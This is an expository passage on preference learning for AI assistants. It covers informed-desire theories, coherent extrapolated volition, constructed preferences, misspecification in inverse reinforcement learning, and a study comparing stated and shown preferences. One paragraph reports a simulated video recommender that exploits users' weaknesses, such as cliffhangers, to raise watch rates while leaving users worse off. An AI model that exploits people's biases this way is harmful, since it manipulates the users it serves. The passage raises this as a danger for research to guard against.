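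Choices, such as Ana's when she turned down the promotions, seem more reliable because other people can observe them, but they are more plausibly evidence of preferences than the preferences themselves. That leaves open what the preferences are. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Chris Heathwood (2017) distinguishes what a person wants in a merely behavioural sense from what she wants in a fuller sense. Suppose Ana is disposed to answer work emails at midnight, but takes no pleasure in it and would be relieved if a power cut stopped her. If her choices simply were her preferences, an assistant that brought her more midnight email would be serving her well.

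### What she would want if she knew more

A natural fix is to ask what Ana would want if she had the facts right. John Stuart Mill suggested a version of this in the nineteenth century. He held that if a person who knows two options fully prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option does more for her well-being. Henry Sidgwick later wrote of what someone would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it.

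Richard Brandt turned the idea into a procedure in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when they could make a difference. He called a desire rational if it survived this process. Ana would picture the broken nights, the weeks without colleagues and her father's relief at having her there, and see whether she still wanted to keep working. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. The last condition matters for Ana because she is tired, and information alone would not change that.

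Loeb (1995) thinks such theories fail to do justice to the intuition that makes them attractive, that desires improve with information. He blames their causal approach. On these theories, what matters is what a person would come to want after exposure to the facts, but a fact can change a desire without giving any reason for the change. A vivid film of a stroke ward might put Ana off caring for anyone, even if she learned nothing new from it. Loeb also objects to Brandt's account because the way the facts are presented makes a difference. If Ana would want one thing after the film and another after reading a leaflet with the same facts, her informed desire depends on who prepared the material.

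### The advice of an improved self

An informed Ana is also a less reliable guide because she no longer has Ana's needs. If a course on looking after stroke patients would do Ana a lot of good, an Ana who already knew everything would still not want to attend. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. A theory commits it by defining what is good for someone in terms of an imagined change in her, when that change alters what she needs.

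Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) offers a way to avoid this problem, in a passage quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007). Railton imagines an actual person, A, and an improved version, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and knows everything about A's constitution, history and circumstances. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual position, rather than what A+ wants for himself. The improved Ana doesn't need the course, but she would want the ordinary Ana to sign up for it.

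The improved Ana is limited in what she can recommend. Suppose she knows that Ana's father will have a second, fatal stroke in six weeks. She would like Ana to drop everything now, but Ana has no evidence of this, and resigning tomorrow would be rash given what Ana knows. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that an improved self cannot want the actual person to have a desire that would be irrational for that person. The improved Ana can therefore recommend only what she could support with information she could reliably convey. An assistant that forecasts better than Ana but cannot show her why its forecast is right is in a similar position.

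In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Connie Rosati (1995) doubts that the advice would have much authority for the actual person. To understand Ana's options completely, an advisor would need emotional capacities that Ana may lack, and might then care about things that don't matter to Ana. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, compares this to telling someone who hates chocolate to order chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Robert Noggle describes a similar intuition behind all desire-based theories, that the standards by which we judge a person's life should not be completely alien to her own ends.

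Sobel replies that a good can suit someone before she wants it. Visitors to a town ask local people which restaurants are good, and it would be strange for the visitors to refuse this information because it might produce alien desires. This is a good answer where Ana and her advisor differ only in information, but a weaker one where the advisor also feels things that Ana cannot. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, instead counts a person's ideals among her motivations. If Ana hopes to become more patient, an advisor who speaks for that hope is not alien to her.

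Rosati's own proposal, as Sobel describes it, relies on the desires people would have under conditions they themselves find authoritative when sober and aware. Ana might say that she trusts what she wants after a week of good sleep but not what she wants at two in the morning. These meta-preferences would then help choose the conditions under which her desires count, but this risks circularity because someone has to decide when to ask her for them.

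### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied a similar idea to all of humankind. He wanted to give a superintelligent AI a task that would not make its programmers' moral mistakes permanent. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is what humankind would want after a long series of such corrections.

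| Clause | What it adds |
|---|---|
| "knew more" | Correct beliefs, as with Fred and the boxes. |
| "thought faster" | More time and more intelligence. A person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would see a simpler way after another week's thought. |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | Freedom from motives that people disown. Fred decides to kill Steve and gives public-spirited reasons, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. The decision is not part of his volition. |
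| "had grown up farther together" | The influence people have on one another, since nobody grows up alone in a padded cell. |
| "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" | Caution about decisions that humanity has not made yet. Where the outcome is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open. |
| "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" | Attention to strength as well as numbers. A strong, consistent preference held by 10% of people might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%. |
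| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | A say over the inputs. Only the desires that a person would want to count do count. |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Permission for the procedure to rewrite or replace itself. |

The early clauses of CEV fit Ana's case, although CEV is not a method for advising one person. Knowing more would include knowing about the three-day week, and with more thought she might find the arrangement with her brother. If part of her wants to leave work so that the neighbours will think her a devoted daughter, and she would rather not have that motive, we would discount it under the clause about the people we wish we were.

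Yudkowsky names three ways an extrapolation can go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person, ranging from a result she would readily agree with to one she would find incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky thinks a person helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. He thinks a superintelligence needs different precautions, and he would make it slower to promote things than to prevent them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach huge value to cheesecake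 for reasons we cannot grasp. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

CEV requires people's wishes to converge as they learn and reflect, and it isn't clear that they would. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting and becoming chief, with a computer scientist who cares about the long-run behaviour of an abstract grid of cells. If circumstances can shape wants this much, the result may depend on which experiences the extrapolation includes and in what order. Yudkowsky accepts part of this. He imagines a hunter-gatherer named Fred who studies for years until he can write an AI, and says that different possible versions of Fred would probably write different AIs.

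He also allows that different reasonable starting procedures might lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard, and he is content with any that would be a nice place to live. This is sensible if the main aim is to avoid disaster, but it means giving up the idea that there is one thing humanity really wants. Yudkowsky presents CEV as an *initial dynamic*, a first procedure for finding out which procedure people would prefer. If the results are too chaotic, he wants it to fail visibly and safely.

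### Comparing lives that nobody could live together

An ideal advisor has to compare whole lives, and it is hard to see how one person could know what all of them are like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this makes the approach unworkable. One of his examples is that nobody can know from experience what all her possible first kisses would be like, because after one of them she is no longer someone who has never kissed anybody.

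*Against utilitarianism*, by the pseudonymous writer gwern, outlines Sobel's argument. An advisor who lives through a person's possible lives in sequence remembers the earlier ones, so she does not experience the later ones as the actual person would. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she ends up with separate judgements that may contradict each other. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's underlying worry that the limits these theories remove have "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

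Rosati's version concerns how choices shape character. Choosing peach ice cream over liquorice doesn't change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of close attention to other people and one of determined obtuseness means deciding which sensibilities to develop. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that she had no personality of her own, and so no basis for preferring either. Ana's choice is less extreme, but ten years of caring for her father might make her more patient and less ambitious, and she might come to prefer whichever life she had lived.

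Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that such an advisor is hard to imagine. He also suggests that "full information" could mean everything a person is capable of knowing, which is a much lower standard. gwern points out that Sobel's argument relies on the premise that an ideal judge must never err, and that no moral system could meet this requirement. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis gwern summarises, proposes comparing lives two at a time and accepting a ranking that is accurate but imprecise, as people already do with ice cream. One of gwern's readers suggests that two lives may be incomparable if some informed versions of a person would recommend one and some the other.

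These replies defend the appeal to informed desires by claiming less for it. This matters little for an assistant, which will never have full information about Ana. But the question of what she would want if fully informed may then have no answer for the choices that would change her most.

### Why correct a desire at all?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) uses an analogy to raise a more basic problem. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to keep her watch's battery charged, because the time does not depend on the watch and a charged battery makes the watch more likely to show it correctly. But if the watch determined the time, so that it was ten past three whenever the hands pointed there, no reading could be wrong, and she would have no reason to charge the battery for accuracy.

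*Subjectivists* about well-being hold that something is good for Ana because she wants it. Enoch asks why they would then appeal to what she would want if she had more information. If the information brings her desires closer to what is good for her, then what is good for her did not depend on her desires, and subjectivism is false. If there is no independent good for her desires to get closer to, subjectivists have no reason to prefer her informed desires to her actual ones. They could answer that informed desires lead to more plausible verdicts, but Enoch thinks a theory needs more support than that, because people could design any number of theories to give plausible verdicts.

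Sobel answers that information corrects a person's picture of the option, not her view of its value. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, the testers have her cleanse her palate between flavours and vary the order in which she tries them, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. They want her to react to the ice cream itself, and they don't need to believe that she has a correct favourite independent of what she likes. Similarly, if Ana pictures her job as it was before her father's stroke, her wish to keep it is not really a wish for the job she would have now.

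This seems to meet Enoch's objection, but only for some of the improvements that philosophers have proposed. It gives a reason to correct Ana's picture of her options, but not obviously a reason to make her calmer, cleverer or more like the person she wishes she were, unless the change helps her see the options accurately. Several clauses of CEV therefore need some other justification, perhaps that people themselves want these improvements. Sobel also says that his rationale for an idealisation weakens to the extent that it cannot provide a perfect forecast. He had argued in 1994 that no one could have a perfect forecast of every option, and he acknowledges that this difficulty remains. Enoch has since replied to him in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

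Enoch concedes that his objection is not a problem for people who openly propose to revise the everyday idea of value instead of analysing it. A developer could take this approach and choose informed desires as a target because doing so makes a better assistant, without claiming to have discovered what "good for Ana" always meant.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise a related assumption in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). Behavioural economists have shown that choices often depend on details that seem irrelevant, such as where a cafeteria puts the cake. Many still want policy to give people what they prefer, so they try to work out what people would choose if they made no errors. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification. They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational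 agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that economists have not explained what mental process would give this inner agent consistent preferences.

Suppose a customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. Even with perfect reasoning, memory and self-control, he may feel more like eating whatever he sees first, and feeling like cake is not a mistake in reasoning. Removing his errors then leaves two preferences, one for each layout of the counter, and no reason to treat one rather than the other as his true preference.

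Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can try to correct errors without believing in any inner agent. That is fair for clear mistakes. If a woman with a nut allergy orders a dish because she wrongly thinks it contains no nuts, we can see her mistake without a theory of her inner self. The inner-agent criticism has more force where no particular belief is false. It also applies to the choice rule that developers use to fit reward models, which treats choices as the result of fixed scores plus random error. The fitting procedure will produce fixed scores even if the people making the comparisons have none.

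### Preferences that people make when they need them

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people often put together a preference when a question calls for one, using whatever considerations come to mind, rather than looking up one they already have. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated the idea in 1990 with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. The third umpire's view matches Slovic's account of preferences. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which people's answers reverse when the experimenter changes the form of the question.

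In a 2006 collection with the same title, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic write that people are likely to construct their preferences when the options are unfamiliar, when the options force a trade-off between things they know they want, or when they have to turn their feelings into a number. Ana faces the first two difficulties, because she has never been a carer and has to weigh her father against her work. If the assistant asks her to rate each option from 1 to 10, it adds the third.

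Before Ana decides, there may therefore be no fact about whether she prefers to stay or to leave. If so, more data would not reveal her preference. Her decision still wouldn't be arbitrary, because she does not want her father to fall on the stairs with nobody there, and she enjoys being good at her job. Those preferences are probably stable and rule out many options, but they may not be enough to single one out.

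Under this thesis, an idealised preference would be one that Ana would construct under good conditions, and she might construct different ones on different days for equally good reasons. For this kind of question, the watch in Enoch's analogy does determine the time. Developers can still ask whether Ana reached her decision in a way she would endorse, but they cannot check whether it matches a preference she already had.

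### Standards for the role

If people often construct their preferences, developers could aim for AI that meets the standards of a good assistant instead of AI that satisfies those preferences, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose. Systems with narrower jobs would have to meet the standards of those jobs. For example, a translation tool should translate accurately even if the user would be happier with a more flattering version. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect many systems with different standards, instead of one system that adds up everybody's preferences. They would keep learned reward functions for narrow tasks where people are willing to measure their different values on a single scale.

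The proposal would change what developers ask raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that present methods confuse judgements about a particular norm, such as honesty, with overall preferences. A rater who likes flattery might correctly answer "Which reply is more honest?" but choose the other reply when asked "Which reply do you prefer?" Training on answers to the first question would at least not reward flattery directly.

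Human professions offer some support for this approach. A good solicitor explains the options, checks that her client understands them, and follows his instructions. She can do this without a theory of his true preferences, but she needs to know what he is trying to achieve, and an assistant would need to know the same about Ana.

The source of the standards is also unclear. The proposal requires the people affected to agree on them, and in Ana's case those people might include her father, her brother and her employer. Their agreement would depend partly on what they want from assistants, and those wants can be misinformed or constructed on the spot like any others. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a standard is good. Doctors once commonly kept a cancer diagnosis from the patient, and many regarded that as good practice. Assistants like Ana's are so new that people have had little time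 to find comparable mistakes in the standards for them.

### What a developer would measure

Each of these positions implies a different way of checking whether an assistant is serving someone well.

| Target | What to measure | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Present desires | Whether people get what they ask for | Whether she keeps her job |
| Choices | What people do when they have real alternatives | The promotions and how she spends her leave |
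| Informed desires | Whether a preference survives accurate information and some experience of the options | Whether she still wants to stay after a trial month as a carer |
| Advice of an improved self | Whether people who later know more think the advice was right and usable at the time | What she thinks of the advice two years on |
| CEV | Whether predictions of people's considered views agree when the predictions start from different assumptions | Whether several simulated years of reflection lead to the same place |
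| Constructed preferences | Whether an answer holds when the question changes, and whether the person endorses how she reached it | Whether "leave your job" and "move in with your father" get the same answer |
| Role standards | Conduct, judged against an agreed standard | Whether the assistant explained the options and left the decision to her |

A thumbs-up is very easy to collect, but it comes closest to measuring present desires. Asking Ana in two years is slower, and by then the life she chose will have shaped her opinion of it. Nobody can observe A+ or humanity's extrapolated volition, so a developer would have to rely on predictions and could only check whether different predictions agreed.

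The developer can first check whether Ana's answer changes as she learns more, rests and hears the question reworded. If it stays the same, several of these theories will lead to the same help, so the developer need not choose between them. If it keeps changing, the developer can't find out which answer to act on by collecting more of them.

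## Can preferences be worked out from behaviour and words?

Suppose Ana does have a stable preference about her job and her father, one that stays the same when she is rested, learns new facts or hears the question reworded. The assistant still has to work it out using only what she does and what she tells it.

### Working backwards from choices

To infer a reward function from what someone does, inverse reinforcement learning has to assume a rule by which wants produce choices. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list three rules in common use. *Optimality* assumes that people always take the best available action. *Boltzmann rationality*, which developers also use to fit reward models, assumes that they usually do, with

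P(action a) ∝ e^(βQ(a))

where Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect if she takes action a and chooses as well as possible afterwards. *Maximal causal entropy* assumes that people trade reward against keeping their behaviour varied.

Suppose the assistant notices that Ana visits her father on 73% of the weekends when she could either visit him or stay at home. At least three explanations fit this pattern equally well.

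| Assumed β | Value of visiting minus value of staying | Predicted share of visits | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | She prefers visiting and chooses fairly carelessly |
| 2 | 0.5 | 73% | She prefers visiting by less and chooses more carefully |
| −1 | −1 | 73% | She prefers staying at home and tends to choose what she likes less |

Confusing a β of 1 with a β of 2 does little harm if the assistant is only planning Ana's weekends, because she prefers visiting in both cases. The confusion would matter if the assistant had to weigh her preference against her brother's. If β is −1, however, the assistant should encourage her to stay at home. Most algorithms exclude this explanation because their designers assume β is positive.

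Seeing Ana in a new situation could settle a more ordinary ambiguity, such as why she turned down the promotions. If she accepted one in her father's town, she probably turned down the others because of distance. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that watching someone in enough different environments can remove this kind of ambiguity, but their result assumes that the person chooses optimally.

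### When the observer doesn't know how someone chooses

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They call whatever turns a person's wants into behaviour a *planner*, which includes all of her biases and mistakes. If R is her reward function, p her planner and π her policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, then

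p(R) = π

They give the observer complete knowledge of π, so there is nothing left to learn by watching. The observer still has to split π into a planner and a reward function, and any reward function at all will do. For whatever R someone proposes, there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces π. The proof takes one line, and the consequences are severe. However the AI decides to act, some reward function consistent with the observations makes its regret at least half as large as the worst regret possible. (Regret is how much less reward it gets than it could have.)

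Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They construct three explanations that fit any policy perfectly.

| Explanation | How Ana chooses | What she wants | What the assistant would conclude |
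|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what she does | All her choices were right, including those she regrets |
| Anti-rational | She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | To avoid exactly what she does | It should steer her away from everything she chooses |
| Indifferent | She behaves as she does regardless of what she wants | Nothing, because every outcome scores zero | Nothing it does can help or harm her |

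None of these is a sensible account of Ana, but all are about as simple as an explanation can be. Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour can be used to compute her policy, so together they can't be much simpler than the policy. Each explanation in the table consists of the policy plus a few lines of code. A sensible explanation has to contain more. In one experiment on *anchoring*, for example, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants and mistakes would have to specify the strength of every such bias. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones.

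Even if that conjecture is wrong, simplicity doesn't distinguish the right explanation from its opposite. Let −p be a planner that does with any reward function what p would do with the negative of that function. If p and R explain Ana's behaviour, then so do −p and −R, and the second explanation is longer by only two minus signs. An observer who relied on simplicity would have almost no reason to believe that she wants her father to be well rather than ill.

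The result depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation takes a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex would exclude the three explanations in the table, but not mixtures of them, such as one in which Ana is indifferent on weekdays and perfectly rational at weekends.

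### What people assume about one another

People still work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake.

Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds both of the remaining tens. She calls, which settles the hand and sends the money to the winner. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he has the tens. She calls in either case, even though the two reward functions are exact opposites.

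One way to work out what Alice wants is to watch her on other occasions. If she sees Bob's cards, knows she will win and calls, she presumably wants the money, but this assumes that people who know what an action will do generally want the result. With a strange enough planner, a lovesick Alice could still behave exactly like a greedy one. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could also check whether her code estimates Bob's hand from the cards or from his manner. Her behaviour doesn't provide this evidence, but the observer has to be sure that a variable labelled "cards" really represents the cards. Doing the same with a human brain would require a much better understanding of how brains represent things.

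In the example of the weekend visits, the observer only needs to assume that Ana is more likely to choose what she prefers, which makes β positive. This very modest assumption does not rule out the "rational" explanation, in which her mistakes count as things she wants. To rule that out, the observer has to say which of her choices might be mistakes.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed for two kinds of mistake when inferring preferences: false beliefs and inconsistency over time. Ana never asked to work three days a week, but she hadn't heard that she could, so her silence is little evidence of whether she wants to. Inconsistency often comes from *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward's pull grows sharply as it gets close. Suppose the present value of a reward is its size divided by one plus the delay in days.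 A quiet evening is worth 5 to Ana, and having phoned a care agency is worth 8, but she doesn't get that benefit until the next day. Ten days ahead, phoning looks better, at 8/12 or 0.67 against 5/11 or 0.45. On the evening itself, the quiet evening looks better, at 5 against 4. An observer who assumes consistent choice would see her put off the call every night and conclude that she doesn't want a carer.

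Evans and colleagues also gave human subjects the same observations as their model. Like the model, the subjects explained choices by systematic departures from optimal behaviour, and they seemed to take these into account when inferring preferences. This suggests that researchers can write down at least some of the assumptions people use to do this.

A complete list of assumptions would be much longer. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples ranging from the obvious (someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry) to the contestable (moral values matter more than tastes). They think writing out the whole set by hand would be prohibitively complex. An AI could try to learn the assumptions by studying how people judge one another, but those judgements also come from hidden planners, so the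 AI would still need some assumption to start from. People also disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

Knowledge of people's mistakes also helps anyone who wants to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. A user's chance of watching to the end depended equally on how well the video matched their preferences and how well it exploited weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. When the system used information about both to get videos watched, users finished about 77% of them, but their average score was −2.4, which meant they would have been better off doing something else. When the system always chose the video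 the user would like best, users finished only about 46% but scored about +3. Gorman and Armstrong assumed that users gain nothing from having their weaknesses exploited, so the simulation illustrates the danger without measuring it. They recommend learning values directly instead of learning biases and deducing values from them. That would be safer, but any method that relies on behaviour needs some account of people's mistakes.

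### When the assumed rule is slightly wrong

Even a reasonable rule for how Ana chooses will be a simplification. Skalse and Abate cite work that found detectable differences between human behaviour and data generated from the standard rules. These differences may not matter to an engineer who only wants a robot to copy an expert, but they matter a great deal if the aim is to find out what a person wants.

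Some errors are harmless. If the true rule is Boltzmann rationality and the observer has the wrong positive β, the inferred reward function still ranks every course of action correctly, as with the first two explanations of Ana's weekends. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that other errors are much more dangerous. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all courses of action identically. If the observer is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, or about how actions lead to outcomes, none of the three standard rules can guarantee an error below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate regard as very large.

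A made-up example shows how such a small mistake can do this. Suppose the assistant assumes that Ana values a reward next year at 0.90 of the same reward today. A reward function that fits her choices will still fit them if it also includes a loss of 90,000 points for starting a particular evening course and a gain of 100,000 a year later, because 0.90 × 100,000 is 90,000 and the two cancel out. No record of her behaviour could therefore rule out this addition. But if she really values next year's rewards at 0.91, the course is worth an extra 1,000 points, which could outweigh everything else in her life. An AI that used this reward function with the correct discount rate would enrol her almost regardless of what she had to give up.

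Nobody would believe that an evening course was worth so much to Ana, so one possible remedy is to rule out implausible reward functions. Skalse and Abate prove that accuracy isn't guaranteed when any reward function is allowed, but they acknowledge that restricting the candidates might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward function is still among them. The theorems also don't establish how large the errors usually are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong model of the chooser can cause large errors but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Making the models more realistic is therefore worthwhile, even though a nearly correct model isn't guaranteed to give a nearly correct answer.

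An obvious alternative to writing the model by hand is to have an algorithm learn it from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the chooser's biases and the reward function in separate steps, and had significant practical difficulties. Others have studied mistakes about which options a person had, which are easy to make and can be catastrophic in some cases. An assistant that assumed Ana knew about the three-day week would count every month she worked full time as evidence that she preferred full-time work.

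### People who are still learning what they like

The standard rules also assume that a person already knows how good her options are. Ana has never been a carer, so her first few months will involve a lot of trial and error. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from someone in this position if the observer sees her actions but not how rewarding she finds them.

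Abdel Sadek and colleagues first consider a *no-regret* learner, whose average shortfall compared with always taking the best action shrinks towards zero. An observer can easily find her favourite option by predicting that she likes best whatever she did last. Over time this prediction does almost as well as she does. But the observer may learn nothing about how she feels about the other options. If Ana always books the same care agency, she may think the others are terrible, or she may think they are all equally good and see no reason to switch. They prove that no method can reliably distinguish such cases, so if the agency closes, the assistant won't know which one to try next.

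An observer can learn more from someone who keeps choosing imperfectly. The researchers' other model is a learner who follows the Boltzmann rule using her current estimates of how good things are, and whose estimates approach the truth. Here the observer can count how often she chooses each option. If p(a) is the share of choices that go to option a, its estimated value is

R(a) = (1/β)(log p(a) − average of log p over all options)

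when the values are scaled to add up to zero. For example, suppose Ana spends 70 of 100 free evenings with her father, 20 with friends and 10 catching up on work. With β at 1, the estimates are about 1.07, −0.19 and −0.88. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, if she learns quickly enough and keeps trying every option, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. They obtain a similar result when the options depend on the situation. Whether comparable guarantees hold for other measures of error, including one that asks only whether the observer has found her best option, is still an open question.

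These results require many repeated choices, so they are more useful for Ana's choices about her evenings than for her decision about her job. They also assume that the observer knows β and that the person's true values stay fixed while she discovers her preferences. If caring for her father changes what Ana enjoys, her later choices will be evidence about a different set of preferences.

### Matching her concepts

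An observer could get all of this right and still misunderstand what Ana wants. She wants her father to be safe, to feel at home and to be himself again. These are concepts in her picture of the world, and she cannot observe any of them directly. The assistant's picture may be built from other things, such as fall-sensor readings, medication records and the number of times he leaves the house.

In a 2020 essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth called this the *pointers problem*. He argued that what people value depends on hidden variables in their models of the world, while an AI has to act in the real world using its own model. If Z stands for the things Ana cares about, as she conceives of them, she prefers the action with the highest expected utility u(Z), calculated from her own beliefs. Even an AI that knew u would still have to find whatever corresponds to Z in its own model.

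Showing people outcomes and asking them to choose runs into the same problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from two possible worlds, one of which has a genocide in a country that the pictures don't show. She rates the worlds about equally, though she would care enormously about the genocide if she knew of it. The AI would already need to know what matters to her to show her the right pictures.

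The AI also can't just copy Ana's model, because some of it is wrong. For example, she may wrongly believe that a handrail has made the bathroom safe. A helpful assistant keeps her concept of safety but not her belief about the handrail. This is straightforward when the concept has an obvious counterpart in reality. It is harder when she wants her father to be himself again, because a stroke may have changed him in ways that make it unclear what would count as being himself. In the extreme case, a person may care about something that doesn't exist, such as a ghost's contentment.

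Language models learn from so much human writing that they probably have a good grasp of how people ordinarily use words like "safe". That should make the pointers problem less severe for them than for a system that learned only from sensors. We can be less sure of this in unusual cases, where the model's concept might differ from Ana's without either of them detecting it.

### Minds that nobody can ask

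Biologists who study animal welfare have to rely on behaviour. In the 1970s the zoologist Marian Dawkins began giving hens a choice of living conditions. Hens preferred an outdoor run to a battery cage, but hens used to cages were slower to choose the run. A single test on those birds could have suggested that they liked cages. Hens also preferred a litter floor to a wire one, even when the cage with litter was smaller.

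A choice between two floors shows which one a hen prefers, but not whether she would much mind going without it. Dawkins therefore borrowed a method from economics and measured how much hens would give up for what they chose. An experimenter makes something harder to get, for instance by requiring more work for it or by making the hen give up feeding time, and sees whether she still chooses it. Food is a useful comparison because hungry animals will work hard for it. If a hen keeps choosing litter as it becomes harder to get, litter is probably closer to a necessity than a luxury for her.

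This gives researchers something that simple choices don't, a measure of how strong a want is compared with another want of the same animal. It still relies on assumptions. A hen that won't peck a key to get litter may not want litter, or she may not connect pecking with litter. Researchers also take for granted that hens generally choose what they want, which seems entirely reasonable but is a normative assumption all the same. (With AI systems the difficulty is almost the reverse, since they readily describe their own wants but it is unclear whether the descriptions are accurate.)

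### Telling an AI or showing it

The assistant can avoid some of these problems by asking Ana. Her answers may reveal a false belief or explain why she turned down the promotions. But Gorman and Armstrong note that people often don't state what they really want. Companies have found both what people say and what they do to be unreliable evidence. Netflix relied on customers' ratings and later found that what they watched was more useful for its business. In another case, researchers found that some clicks came from users who were struggling to find what they needed, so a system that maximised clicks would have made their experience worse.

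Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two approaches directly. In online sessions between February and April 2026, American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. They then wrote instructions, in their own words, for an AI that would make similar choices for them. They could look back at their choices while writing and had to spend at least a minute on the instructions. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to test the AI. Each participant had a chance of being paid according to the AI's choices, which gave them a reason to write useful instructions. Ellis and Huang excluded people who gave uninformative instructions or pasted in text, which left 267 participants.

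For each person, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the 13 earlier choices and another saw only the written instructions. Both tried to predict the 13 new choices.

| What the AI had to go on | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from those choices | 73% |

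The advantage of choices over instructions is statistically clear but small, at less than half a question in 13. General knowledge of how people choose accounted for most of the AI's success. Two choices from the harder questions were enough to match the written instructions, but two from the easy questions were not, because almost everybody answers those the same way. A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices predicted 75% correctly, so Claude seems to have used the choices about as well as that model did.

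The written instructions did worse mainly because people found it hard to put their preferences into words. When Claude wrote instructions from the same choices, the gap almost disappeared, so the information can be put into words. Claude's instructions were on average over six times as long as people's and used terms such as "expected" and "value" far more often, while people were more likely to write about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning.

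Some preferences are also harder to describe than others. Many people prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. The second pair divides both chances by four, so standard theory predicts that people will choose the same prize both times. Someone with these preferences who writes "I like to play it safe" describes the first choice correctly but misleads the AI about the second. Ellis and Huang tested participants for patterns of this kind. Among those who showed none, choices and instructions worked about equally well. With each additional pattern, accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points for instructions and 2.6 for choices.

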